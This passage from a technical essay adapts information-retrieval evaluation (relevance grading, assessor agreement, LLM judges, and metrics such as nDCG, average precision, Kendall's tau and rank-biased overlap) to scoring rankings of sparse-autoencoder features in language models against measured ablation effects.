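### Features in place of documents

| In retrieval | In feature ranking |
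|---|---|
| Query | One input, its output and the output score |
| Document | An active feature-token pair |
| Relevance judgment | The measured effect of ablating that pair |
| Description of what the searcher wants | The ablation protocol |
| Search engine under test | A score such as gradient times activation |

The two columns don't match perfectly, because a feature can make the output less likely, whereas a document is at worst useless to the searcher. A scale from irrelevant to highly relevant can't represent this negative effect.

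Measured effects also depend on the ablation protocol, so a collection has to store the whole protocol along with the effects.

Two duplicate features may both look irrelevant when judged separately, so if an evaluator suspects duplicates, the collection should also include their joint effect. In document retrieval, by contrast, assessors usually judge each document on its own, and two copies of a good document both count as relevant.

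Finally, all the queries in a retrieval collection share the same documents, while a feature-token pair exists in only one prompt. Every new prompt therefore needs its own judgments, though these take computing time instead of an assessor's time.

### Turning effects into grades

Grading features starts with setting a noise floor, below which an effect counts as zero. Setting an inactive feature to zero leaves the model's vectors unchanged, so any change in the output score must come from rounding or from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly. A few dozen such runs give a floor for this numerical noise.

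The evaluator can use random edits to set a stricter minimum effect for relevance. They randomly pick features that are inactive on the prompt, scale each feature's decoder direction to the length of the contribution being tested, and subtract these vectors one at a time. These effects show how far an arbitrary edit of that size moves the output. If removing the tested feature has no larger effect, the result is poor evidence that its particular direction mattered, and the feature should get a grade of zero.

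With thousands of candidates, the floor has to be high. If it is the 95th percentile of the random effects, about 5% of the pairs that matter no more than a random edit will still pass, or 500 out of 10,000. At the 99.9th percentile, only about ten would pass, but estimating that percentile takes several thousand random edits.

The next step is to separate the features that support the output from those that oppose it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two goals that researchers have both called "faithfulness": finding the components that help a model do a task, and finding every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. It scores the two goals separately, and feature rankings should also be scored separately for each goal. A signed score can be tested on the supporting features from the top of its ranking and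 on the opposing features from the bottom. Activation strength has no sign, so a fair test compares it with the absolute size of each feature's effect.

The evaluator can then sort the effects into grades. With log-probability as the output score, natural thresholds are available, because a fall of 0.1 lowers the answer's probability by about 10% and a fall of 0.69 halves it. In this invented example, grade 1 starts at a noise floor of 0.05, grade 2 at 0.1 and grade 3 at 0.69:

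| Feature | Fall, zero ablation | Grade | Fall, mean ablation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3 | 0.93 | 3 |
| B | 1.00 | 3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.19 | 2 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| E | −0.40 | 2, opposing | −0.39 | 2, opposing |

Fixed thresholds are better than thresholds set as a fraction of the largest effect, because relative thresholds would give some feature the top grade on every prompt, even one where no single feature had much effect.

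Grades discard information, though. A fall of 0.68 gets a 2 and a fall of 0.70 gets a 3, while falls of 0.70 and 3.0 get the same grade. Retrieval researchers accept this because people can't judge relevance much more finely. Ablation measures effects more finely than that, so the evaluator may as well use the effect itself as the feature's value, with anything below the floor set to zero. But one very large effect can dominate the total, so that a method's result depends almost entirely on whether it found that feature. A sensible compromise is to use continuous values for the main result and grades as a check.

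To test a method that ranks whole features, the evaluator should compare its ranking with the measured effect of removing each feature simultaneously from every token where it is active. For gradient times activation, the matching estimate is the sum of the feature's scores over those tokens.

### Disagreement between assessors

People often disagree about relevance, but this may not undermine the method. Voorhees (1998) found that rankings of search systems on TREC collections hardly changed when different assessors judged relevance, even though their judgments differed substantially. A NIST presentation slide, *Consistency*, gives a mean Kendall's τ of 0.938 between such rankings, with similar results for other query sets, metrics and types of assessor. Kendall's τ is 1 when two orders are identical, and 0.938 means that about 3% of pairs of systems swapped places.

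Those collections had long documents and detailed descriptions of what each searcher wanted. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on TREC Deep Learning 2019, which has short passages, four grades of relevance and queries with no description. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged passages for all 43 queries, with two researchers per query.

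The new assessors' agreement with the original ones was low. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11 to 0.19 with four grades and 0.28 to 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant. The rankings of systems still changed little. Kendall's τ with the original ranking was 0.897 when the judgments came from a mix of old and new assessors and 0.879 when they came from the new ones alone, which means that 5% to 6% of system pairs swapped places.

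Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions, and rejected almost every passage. The question of which features mattered is ambiguous in the same way if the output score isn't specified. An evaluator can remove that ambiguity completely by writing down the protocol, but a searcher's intentions are harder to specify.

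The rankings were stable overall, but systems based on large language models, or trained on their output, changed rank the most. Those that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search ranked significantly lower under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues also turned the new assessors' averaged grades into a ranking and scored it against the original judgments, as if a search engine had produced it. Its score was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best systems score 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may have adapted to one assessor's opinions instead of getting better at search.

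Grading features by both zero ablation and mean ablation is like using two assessors. In the invented example, the two grades match for four of the five features. They differ for feature B, which is active almost everywhere, so mean ablation barely changes its activation. It is more important to score every ranking method against both sets of effects and check whether the same method comes out ahead. It also helps to score the ranking by mean-ablation effect against the zero-ablation grades. If another method scores higher than this ranking, the difference may mainly reflect a closer match to zero ablation, not a better ability to find features that matter under both protocols.

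The retrieval results don't guarantee that method rankings will be as stable for features. Search systems probably keep their order because their scores are averages over dozens of queries and most disagreements don't favor any one system. But zero and mean ablation disagree systematically about features that are active on most tokens, and each favors scores computed with the same baseline. Averaging also doesn't help someone who wants to explain a single answer. Whether feature B was important to that answer depends entirely on which question the evaluator meant to ask.

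### Judgments by people and language models

A person or a language model could also grade features by comparing their descriptions with the prompt and the answer. This takes much less computing than running thousands of ablations, but the judge can only tell whether a feature fits the text, not whether the model used it. For example, Goel and colleagues' two features about green had similar descriptions, but only one affected the answer about the color of grass.

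The largest recent test with a model as the judge is by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They trained one SAE on single tokens of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and another on the model's average vector over a whole turn of a conversation. Claude wrote a description of each feature. For 2,000 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged lists of these descriptions in two ways. In one test, it saw a list and had to pick the matching text out of ten. In the other, it saw a summary of the text with 24 fields and chose which of two lists described the text more completely:

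| Features in the list | Correct text picked | Comparisons won on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token SAE, by maximum activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Single-token SAE, by summed activation | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged SAE | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The turn-averaged features ranked last of these three in the first test and first in the second, so the ranking depends on what the evaluator asks the judge to do. The second result may also be partly due to how Claude wrote the descriptions. It saw whole turns for the turn-averaged features and individual highlighted tokens for the others, so the turn-averaged descriptions may have sounded more like summaries.

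Neither test measures what caused an output, and Der and colleagues note that activation values don't establish causality. One of their examples is the false statement "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." One of the top turn-averaged features was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". A judge would surely call that feature relevant, but its activation is averaged over the whole sentence, including the wrong number, so it may become active only after the model has made the mistake.

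In a separate check, they added features' directions to the model and measured the change in features at later layers. The changes almost always had the same sign as the gradient estimates. The estimates were most accurate, by rank correlation, for the single-token features, which had done worse on completeness. This tests the gradients more than the features, but it does show that how well features describe a text is different from how predictable their causal effects are.

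The descriptions are another weak point. Researchers often grade them by how well a language model can use them to predict where the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found these grades unreliable. For one common grade on Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For three of the four grades tested, the ten highest-graded features from one random draw of texts overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning, so they may be more stable than their grades. Still, an evaluator can't rely on these grades to remove badly described features before showing a list to a judge.

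#### Language models as relevance assessors

In retrieval, where relevance depends on fit with the text, the evidence on language models as relevance judges is mixed. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, kept 256 human judgments per query from a TREC collection and had five language models supply the rest. The models' labels agreed only moderately with human ones, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting rankings of search systems agreed more closely. When systems were scored on their top ten results, the rank correlation with the ranking based only on human judgments was 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and the prompt.

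A control experiment weakens the argument for using language models to compare methods. Labeling every remaining document irrelevant gave an α of −0.34, worse than chance, yet on one metric the resulting order of systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one. A roughly correct order of systems is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right, and explaining one output depends on those labels.

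Small classifiers did much better, with an α of 0.81 to 0.88. Gienapp and colleagues trained one for each query on that query's human judgments. The equivalent for features would be to ablate some features on a prompt and use the results to predict the effects of the others.

They also warn that using the same language model as both search engine and judge is circular, because the model would tend to approve its own choices. Feature evaluations run the same risk when one model writes the descriptions, selects the features that look important and grades the selection.

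Language models can also greatly overrate relevance. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models with four to nine billion parameters. Human assessors had given the top grade to 5.7% of passages, while Aya Expanse 8B gave it to 37.0%. For the three models with the most inflated grades, a linear probe on the model's own activations matched human grades better than the model's written grades did. Part of the problem seems to be how a model converts its assessment into a grade, which an evaluator could correct with a small set of human labels. Larger and newer models may well assess relevance better, but they still couldn't determine whether the model under study used a feature without evidence from interventions.

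People and language models are more useful for judging whether a feature *should* have mattered, which ablation can't show. Marks and colleagues relied on a person for this when they removed the features unrelated to profession from their classifier. An evaluator can record both whether each feature mattered and whether it should have. A feature with a large effect and a description that doesn't fit the task is a good candidate for a bug or a misleading label. If the description fits the task but the feature has no effect, the model probably didn't use it, unless a duplicate hid its effect.

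### Tests with a known answer

Measured effects and judges' opinions are both proxies for how a model really produced its output, which nobody can look up in an ordinary language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to perform a task through a circuit chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues did this for prompts with two names, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. They then checked whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the model's other connections.

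In ordinary models, they had to test the circuits indirectly. They kept a circuit $C$ and replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity from a second prompt, then computed

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. When $f = 1$, the circuit reproduces the model's preference. They averaged $f$ over circuits of many sizes to reward components that help, and averaged $|1-f|$ to reward a close match to the model. A circuit that reaches 1.2 by leaving out an opposing component scores better on the first measure but worse on the second.

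The first column of results below is the chance that a connection in the known circuit outranks one outside it, so higher is better. The other columns give the average of $|1-f|$, so lower is better:

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
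| Gradient attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Integrated gradients did best overall, and simple gradient attribution was often close. Surprisingly, exact patching was the best method in GPT-2 but did poorly in Qwen, and did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Exact patching measures effects directly, so estimation error can't explain the poor results. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together.

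The comparison on the known circuit uses only one model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between methods probably mean little. The tests also cover connections between whole components on a task, not SAE features on one output. Even so, they're a good reason not to treat single ablation effects as the only kind of relevance.

#### Features matched to steps of an algorithm

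The benchmark's second part does test SAE features. It starts from an algorithm the model might be using, such as carrying the one in addition. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but set the features that supposedly represent the carry to their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If those features represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

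Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding the right features. One learned new directions for each step of the algorithm. Others learned to select from existing units, either SAE features or single dimensions of the model's vectors. The simplest method swapped the whole vector. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

| Units swapped | Answer to a science question | Position of that answer | A city's continent | A city's country | Carry |
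|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 88 | 76 | 75 | 57 | 31 |
| Single dimensions | 82 | 63 | 66 | 53 | 33 |
| SAE features | 70 | 54 | 64 | 49 | 32 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 43 | 48 | 49 | 29 |

SAE features were no better than single dimensions, and clearly worse on the science questions. As expected, learned directions did best, because they were the only ones trained to match the human-written algorithm. SAE features may still be useful for explaining outputs, since a model may divide up its work differently from that algorithm. But a feature that ranks first on a prompt about a city's continent may well carry only part of that information.

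The low scores for the carry could mean that every method failed to find it, or that Gemma doesn't add numbers this way. This kind of test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the "known" answer is only a hypothesis about the model unless someone built the model to follow it.

#### Supervised dictionaries

Another approach is to build a small dictionary by hand and use it as a yardstick for SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small and the prompts with two names. They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name (which is the correct answer) and which of the two comes first. The feature for "the answer is John" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

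$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{answer is John}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}].$$

To change the answer from John to Mary, researchers subtract $\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}}$ and add $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as when they patch in the activation from a real prompt about Mary.

For the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues removed one feature and added another, choosing the pair that brought the activation closest to the one from the real prompt. They didn't require an SAE to contain a single feature for John, because several sets of features could represent the same information equally well. Newer kinds of SAE, including TopK, came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on these prompts. The older kind did markedly worse, and worse still when trained on general text, as most public SAEs are.

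The same edits could test a feature ranking. The evaluator would replace the activations of the top few features on a prompt about John with their activations on the prompt about Mary, then check whether the prediction changes as it does when the whole activation is replaced. A ranking is better if this works with its top two features than if it takes the top twenty.

Building such a dictionary takes a lot of work and requires prompts that follow a template and someone to choose the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better. But for an invented fact in a summary of a long document, nobody would know which attributes to try first. Supervised dictionaries are more practical for checking an evaluation before using it on ordinary text. If an ablation pipeline can't find the features for the two names, we have little reason to trust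 its grades elsewhere.

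## Metrics for comparing a ranking with measured effects

After measuring the effect of every feature active on a prompt, an evaluator needs a metric for how well a method's ranking matches those effects. Information retrieval has many such metrics. They measure different things, so which of two rankings scores better can depend on the metric.

A small invented example makes the differences visible. Eight features are active. Removing A lowers the output score by 0.8, B by 0.4, C by 0.2 and D by 0.1, while removing E, F, G or H changes nothing. Three methods rank them as follows:

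| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Activation | E A F B G C D H |
| Gradient × activation | A C D E B F G H |
| Integrated gradients | A B C D E F G H |

The activation order puts a feature with no effect first, while the integrated gradients order exactly matches the order of the measured effects. The gradient order's one serious mistake is putting B, which has the second-largest effect, in fifth place. This can happen when a feature's effect has leveled off.

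### Metrics that reward a good start

The simplest metrics only need to know whether each feature is relevant. Suppose an effect of at least 0.1 counts as relevant, so that A to D qualify. Let $\text{rel}_j$ be 1 if the feature at rank $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the number of relevant features. Then

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{rel}_j, \qquad \text{Recall}@k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{rel}_j, \qquad \text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\text{rel}_j\,P@j .$$

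Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ features that are relevant. Recall at $k$ is the share of all relevant features that appear in the top $k$. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a relevant feature appears. In the activation order, relevant features appear at ranks 2, 4, 6 and 7, where precision is 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and 4/7, so AP is 0.52.

Many other metrics multiply a gain, which depends on how relevant the item is, by a discount that shrinks further down the list. Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, interprets the discount as a model of someone who reads from the top and may stop at any point. Two common examples are discounted cumulative gain (DCG) and rank-biased precision (RBP):

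$$\text{DCG}@k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{g_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{RBP} = (1-p)\sum_{j}\text{rel}_j\,p^{\,j-1}.$$

nDCG divides DCG by the value for the best possible order. The gain $g_j$ can be the measured effect itself, so no relevance threshold is needed. For the gradient order, DCG at 3 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.976. The best order gives 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.152, so nDCG at 3 is 0.85. Search researchers often use $2^{g}-1$ as the gain for graded judgments, but this would exaggerate differences between large effects. An effect of 5 would count 31 times as much as an effect of 1.

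In rank-biased precision (RBP), the reader always looks at the first feature and continues from each feature to the next with probability $p$. The reader looks at two features on average if $p$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. RBP is not divided by the best possible value, so a ranking that puts all four relevant features first scores 0.94 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.59 with $p = 0.8$. Its average over prompts therefore depends partly on how many relevant features each prompt has.

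| Metric | Activation | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Average precision | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| nDCG at 3 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| RBP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The gradient order's mistake doesn't lower its precision at 3. C and D are relevant too, so replacing B with D leaves the score unchanged, although B's effect is four times as large as D's. AP is lower because a relevant feature is in fifth place, but it doesn't depend on which one. The order A B C E D, which misplaces only the weak feature D, also gets an AP of 0.95. nDCG at 3 separates the two orders, with 1.00 for A B C E D and 0.85 for the gradient order.

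The activation order is worse than random by precision, but better than random by nDCG because it ranks the most important feature second. nDCG with effects as gains seems the best main metric when a person will inspect features from the top. If a program will ablate the top 20 together, their order doesn't matter, so a metric without a discount is more suitable.

The cutoff should also match how the ranking will be used. Carterette points out that DCG with a cutoff gives no value to anything a reader finds past it. With a cutoff of 3, the gradient order gets no credit for having B in fifth place. Its nDCG rises to 0.95 when all eight features are counted.

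### Correlation over the whole list

Rank correlations compare two complete orders. Spearman's ρ uses the difference $d_i$ between each feature's two ranks, and Kendall's τ counts pairs of features. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both −1 when one ranking reverses the other and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Spearman's ρ penalizes one large displacement more heavily than several small ones, while Kendall's τ counts every reversed pair equally. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses both to compare ways of evaluating explanations against a known ground truth.

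Neither metric gives extra weight to the features with the largest effects. Suppose 100 features are active, ten with sizable effects and 90 with tiny effects that differ mostly by noise. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,005 (81%) are between two of the 90. A method that ranks the ten perfectly and the rest at random would get a τ of only about 0.19, while one that reverses the ten but gets everything else right would get 0.98.

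A high overall τ can hide disagreement about the top of a ranking. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) gives an example from TREC 8, comparing a ranking of search systems based on full relevance judgments with one based on far fewer. The overall τ was 0.733, but for the ten best systems it was −0.378, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of most pairs of those systems. The overall figure was high partly because τ was 0.955 for the ten worst systems.

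Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. In their invented example, two methods explain why "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." is a positive review. Both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in opposite order. Kendall's τ is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99.

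Pearson's correlation fixes that problem, but with one score so much larger than the rest, it would be close to 1 for almost any order of the other words, even if some of them mattered. Jukić and colleagues also found that real explanation methods agreed more by Pearson than by Kendall, and took this as support for Pearson. That is weak support, because a metric can give higher numbers without being better.

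Pearson's correlation also assumes a roughly linear relationship between scores and effects. *Ties Matter* (2023), which evaluates metrics for machine translation, shows that Pearson can be low for a perfectly ordered but curved relationship, and suggests reporting both Pearson and Kendall when order and linearity matter. For features, Pearson is a useful second check on gradient attribution, which estimates the effect itself. It is less suitable for activation strength, which is not on the same scale as the effect.

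#### Inactive features and ties

Including inactive features can make a useless ranking look almost perfect. For example, a method might give random positive scores to the 100 active features in a dictionary of 16,384. Every inactive feature has a score and an ablation effect of zero. If every active feature has some effect and the evaluator compares absolute sizes, the method correctly orders all 1,628,400 pairs of an active and an inactive feature. Only 4,950 pairs compare two active features, so Kendall's τ-b, a version that adjusts for ties, would be about 0.997.

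Xie and Al-Moubayed's size correlations for single-sentence scores likewise fell when they kept only active features. An evaluator should therefore remove inactive features before computing a correlation. Adding them at the bottom of the ranking doesn't change nDCG or AP, but it makes the random baseline too easy to beat if that baseline shuffles the whole dictionary.

Ties need a rule even among active features, because many effects fall below the noise floor. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) explains the two standard versions of Kendall's τ. τ-a is for comparing a ranking with a true ranking that has no ties, so a method loses credit for tying two items. τ-b is for comparing rankings from two observers, who may be unable to separate some items. Neither version fits a true ranking that has ties, a case Urbano and Marrero leave for future work. The choice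 of version has a large effect when inactive features are included. The random method above would then score about 0.01 with τ-a instead of 0.997.

They suggest that ordering two truly equal items should perhaps count as an error. That seems too strict for features, since it makes no difference to a reader whether E or F comes first. It is simpler to give such pairs a value of zero and divide the result by the value for a perfect order, as nDCG does. In the example, this leaves the 22 pairs with different effects. The gradient order gets 19 right and 3 wrong, so it scores (19 − 3)/22 = 0.73.

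The evaluator should never break ties by feature number. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties by document number makes search rankings look more alike, because it puts tied documents in the same order in both lists. Ties are common in search too, appearing in 72% of rankings across six years of TREC web search results.

### Giving the top more weight

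Yilmaz and colleagues changed Kendall's τ to compare each item only with the items ranked above it. If $C(i)$ of the items above rank $i$ belong above that item in the true order, their AP correlation is

$$\tau_{\text{ap}} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1 .$$

Dividing by $i-1$, the number of items above position $i$, gives mistakes near the top more weight. Their example compares two rankings with a true order of 1 to 8: 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Kendall's τ is 0.643 for both, but the AP correlation is 0.24 for the first, whose errors are in the top half, and 0.77 for the second.

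*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows how much the weighting can matter in a long list. Vigna ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. The number of incoming links and PageRank gave very similar top 20 lists, but their τ was only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, τ was 0.31. Another pair of measures had a τ of 0.92, although one's top 20 was full of obscure pages and the other's was sensible.

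Vigna then weighted each pair of pages by the sum of $1/(r+1)$ for the two pages, where $r$ is a page's rank counted from zero. The correlation rose to 0.95 for the first pair of measures and fell to 0.28 for the second. Weights that fell more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank, gave almost the same results as plain τ. Weights that fell with the square of the rank gave correlations of 1.00 between some measures whose correlation was lower under Vigna's preferred weights. Because the results depend so much on the rate of decay, an evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results.

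Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top of two lists at every depth. If $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ features that the two lists have in common, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d .$$

In rank-biased overlap (RBO), a smaller value of the parameter $p$ puts more weight on the first few ranks. RBO ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and works for lists that contain different features or differ in length. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses RBO instead of Kendall's τ because its lists didn't always contain the same items and because disagreements in long tails could carry too much weight. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) uses RBO to score a search engine's ranking against an ideal one, which is similar to comparing a feature ranking with the order of measured effects.

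Corsi and Urbano give three ways to handle ties in RBO. One treats tied items as sharing a rank, which suits features whose effects are exactly zero. The other two treat a tie as uncertainty about the order, which is more suitable for effects hidden by noise. The table below uses the first for RBO and divides the three correlations by their values for a perfect order:

| Metric | Activation | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Random order, on average |
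|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AP correlation | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

All four metrics reflect the gradient order's mistake, but none of them uses the size of B's effect. If B's effect were 0.21 instead of 0.4, the order of effects and every number in this table would stay the same. nDCG at 3 would instead rise from 0.85 to 0.95, because the mistake would matter less.

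### Rankings with duplicate features

A similar problem arises in web search when the first ten results all repeat the same information. Metrics for diverse results, such as α-nDCG, divide a query into subtopics and reduce the gain for a subtopic that earlier results have covered. In α-nDCG, if $m$ earlier results covered a subtopic, the next result that covers it gets $(1-\alpha)^m$ of the usual gain for that subtopic.

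For features, a group of duplicates can take the place of a subtopic. Suppose either X or Y alone can supply 0.8 of the output score, and Z supplies a separate 0.4. Ablating one feature at a time would give X and Y zero gain. If an evaluator instead gives each of them their joint effect of 0.8, the metric counts the same 0.8 twice. A top two of X and Y then has a DCG of 1.30, while X and Z have only 1.05, although Y adds nothing once X is present.

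With α = 0.5, Y's gain falls to 0.4 and the two lists tie. With α = 1, Y's gain is zero and the list with X and Z scores higher, 1.05 to 0.80. An α of 1 is right for exact duplicates, and a lower value is reasonable if the second feature still adds something. The evaluator should form the groups from joint ablations before scoring any method.

This penalty makes sense only if the goal is a short explanation. For someone who wants to stop the model from producing the output, a ranking that lists both X and Y near the top is more useful, and a deletion curve is a better test.

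### Comparing methods across prompts

A result on one prompt is weak evidence of which method is better in general. The evaluator should compute the metric separately for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling the features from all prompts into one correlation can be badly misleading. If both scores and effects are ten times larger on some prompts than on others, the pooled correlation will be high even if the order within every prompt is random.

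Some prompts give every method a high score, so the comparison should be paired. A paired comparison subtracts one method's score from the other's on each prompt and tests whether the average difference is zero. Suppose two methods have average nDCGs of 0.80 and 0.76 on 50 prompts. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. Treating the two sets as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.12 for the difference. The paired interval is about 0.015 to 0.065, which shows a clear advantage for the first method.

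A paired *t*-test is usually adequate with this many prompts. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. It randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. Resampling the prompts with replacement many times and recomputing the average difference each time gives a confidence interval.

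These methods only work if the prompts are reasonably independent. A hundred versions of the sentence about John and Mary are closer to one independent example than to a hundred, so an evaluator who wants to generalize beyond that template should resample whole tasks. This can widen the interval a lot. When Guo and colleagues accounted for the choice of tasks, their interval for the gradient's lead over FDFI included zero.

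Every comparison should include two baselines. A random order of the active features shows what score a ranking gets with no information, which ranges from 0 to 0.62 in the example. Sorting the features by activation shows whether gradients or extra model runs add anything to what the SAE already provides. Choosing one main metric in advance also helps, because with nine metrics and several cutoffs, some method will probably come first on at least one of them by luck. nDCG and AP are undefined on a prompt where no feature has a measurable effect, so the evaluator should leave such prompts out for all methods and report how many there were.

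### Metrics in explainable retrieval

Researchers who explain search engines have already used several of these ideas. Their "features" are inputs to a ranking model, such as words or precomputed scores for how well a document matches a query, rather than SAE features inside a language model.

The closest precedent is *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024). It explains the order of a whole list of documents by estimating each input feature's Shapley value. Heuss and colleagues computed a more accurate estimate from $2^{16}$ samples and used it as the ground truth. They then measured how many places, on average, each method's ranking was from the true one. The two datasets have 46 features (MQ2008) and 136 features (MSLR-10k), and lower is better:

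| Method | MQ2008, all | MQ2008, top 3 | MSLR-10k, all | MSLR-10k, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.3 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| SHAP, one document at a time | 8.4 | 2.7 | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| RankLIME, averaged | 9.1 | 1.2 | 36.8 | 13.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 3.8 | 0.1 | 26.4 | 0.7 |

Here too, including the less important features changes the result. Ordinary SHAP beats RankLIME on both datasets when all features are counted, but RankLIME does better on the three most important features. RankingSHAP scores best in every comparison, though it had an advantage because it estimates the same quantity as the ground truth, with fewer samples.

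"Top 3" in this table means the three truly most important features. Much like recall, the metric depends on where a method ranked those three. A useless feature in first place lowers the score only if it pushes one of them down. nDCG instead depends on the features the method itself ranked highest.

Heuss and colleagues also compared the attribution values themselves with the ground truth. On MSLR-10k, ordinary SHAP ranked the features much better than chance, but its values had an average error of 0.1746, compared with 0.0005 for random values. This is probably because SHAP's values explain a document's score and are on a different scale from the ground truth. Comparing activation strengths directly with ablation effects would have the same problem.

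Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025) had no ground truth for the attributions in *RankSHAP*, so they used each method's word scores to rebuild the order of the documents and compared it with the search model's order using Kendall's τ. For the top ten documents from a BERT-based model on the MS MARCO dataset, τ was 0.59 for RankSHAP, 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.12 for random word scores. This tests whether an explanation can reproduce the output, which might be possible even if the explanation ranks some words in the wrong order of importance.

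They also report a weighted τ, which weights each pair of documents by the distance between them in the list. Swapping the 1st and 2nd documents counts the same as swapping the 99th and 100th, so a weighted τ doesn't always give more weight to the top of the list. RankSHAP uses nDCG as the quantity to explain, not to score the explanation.

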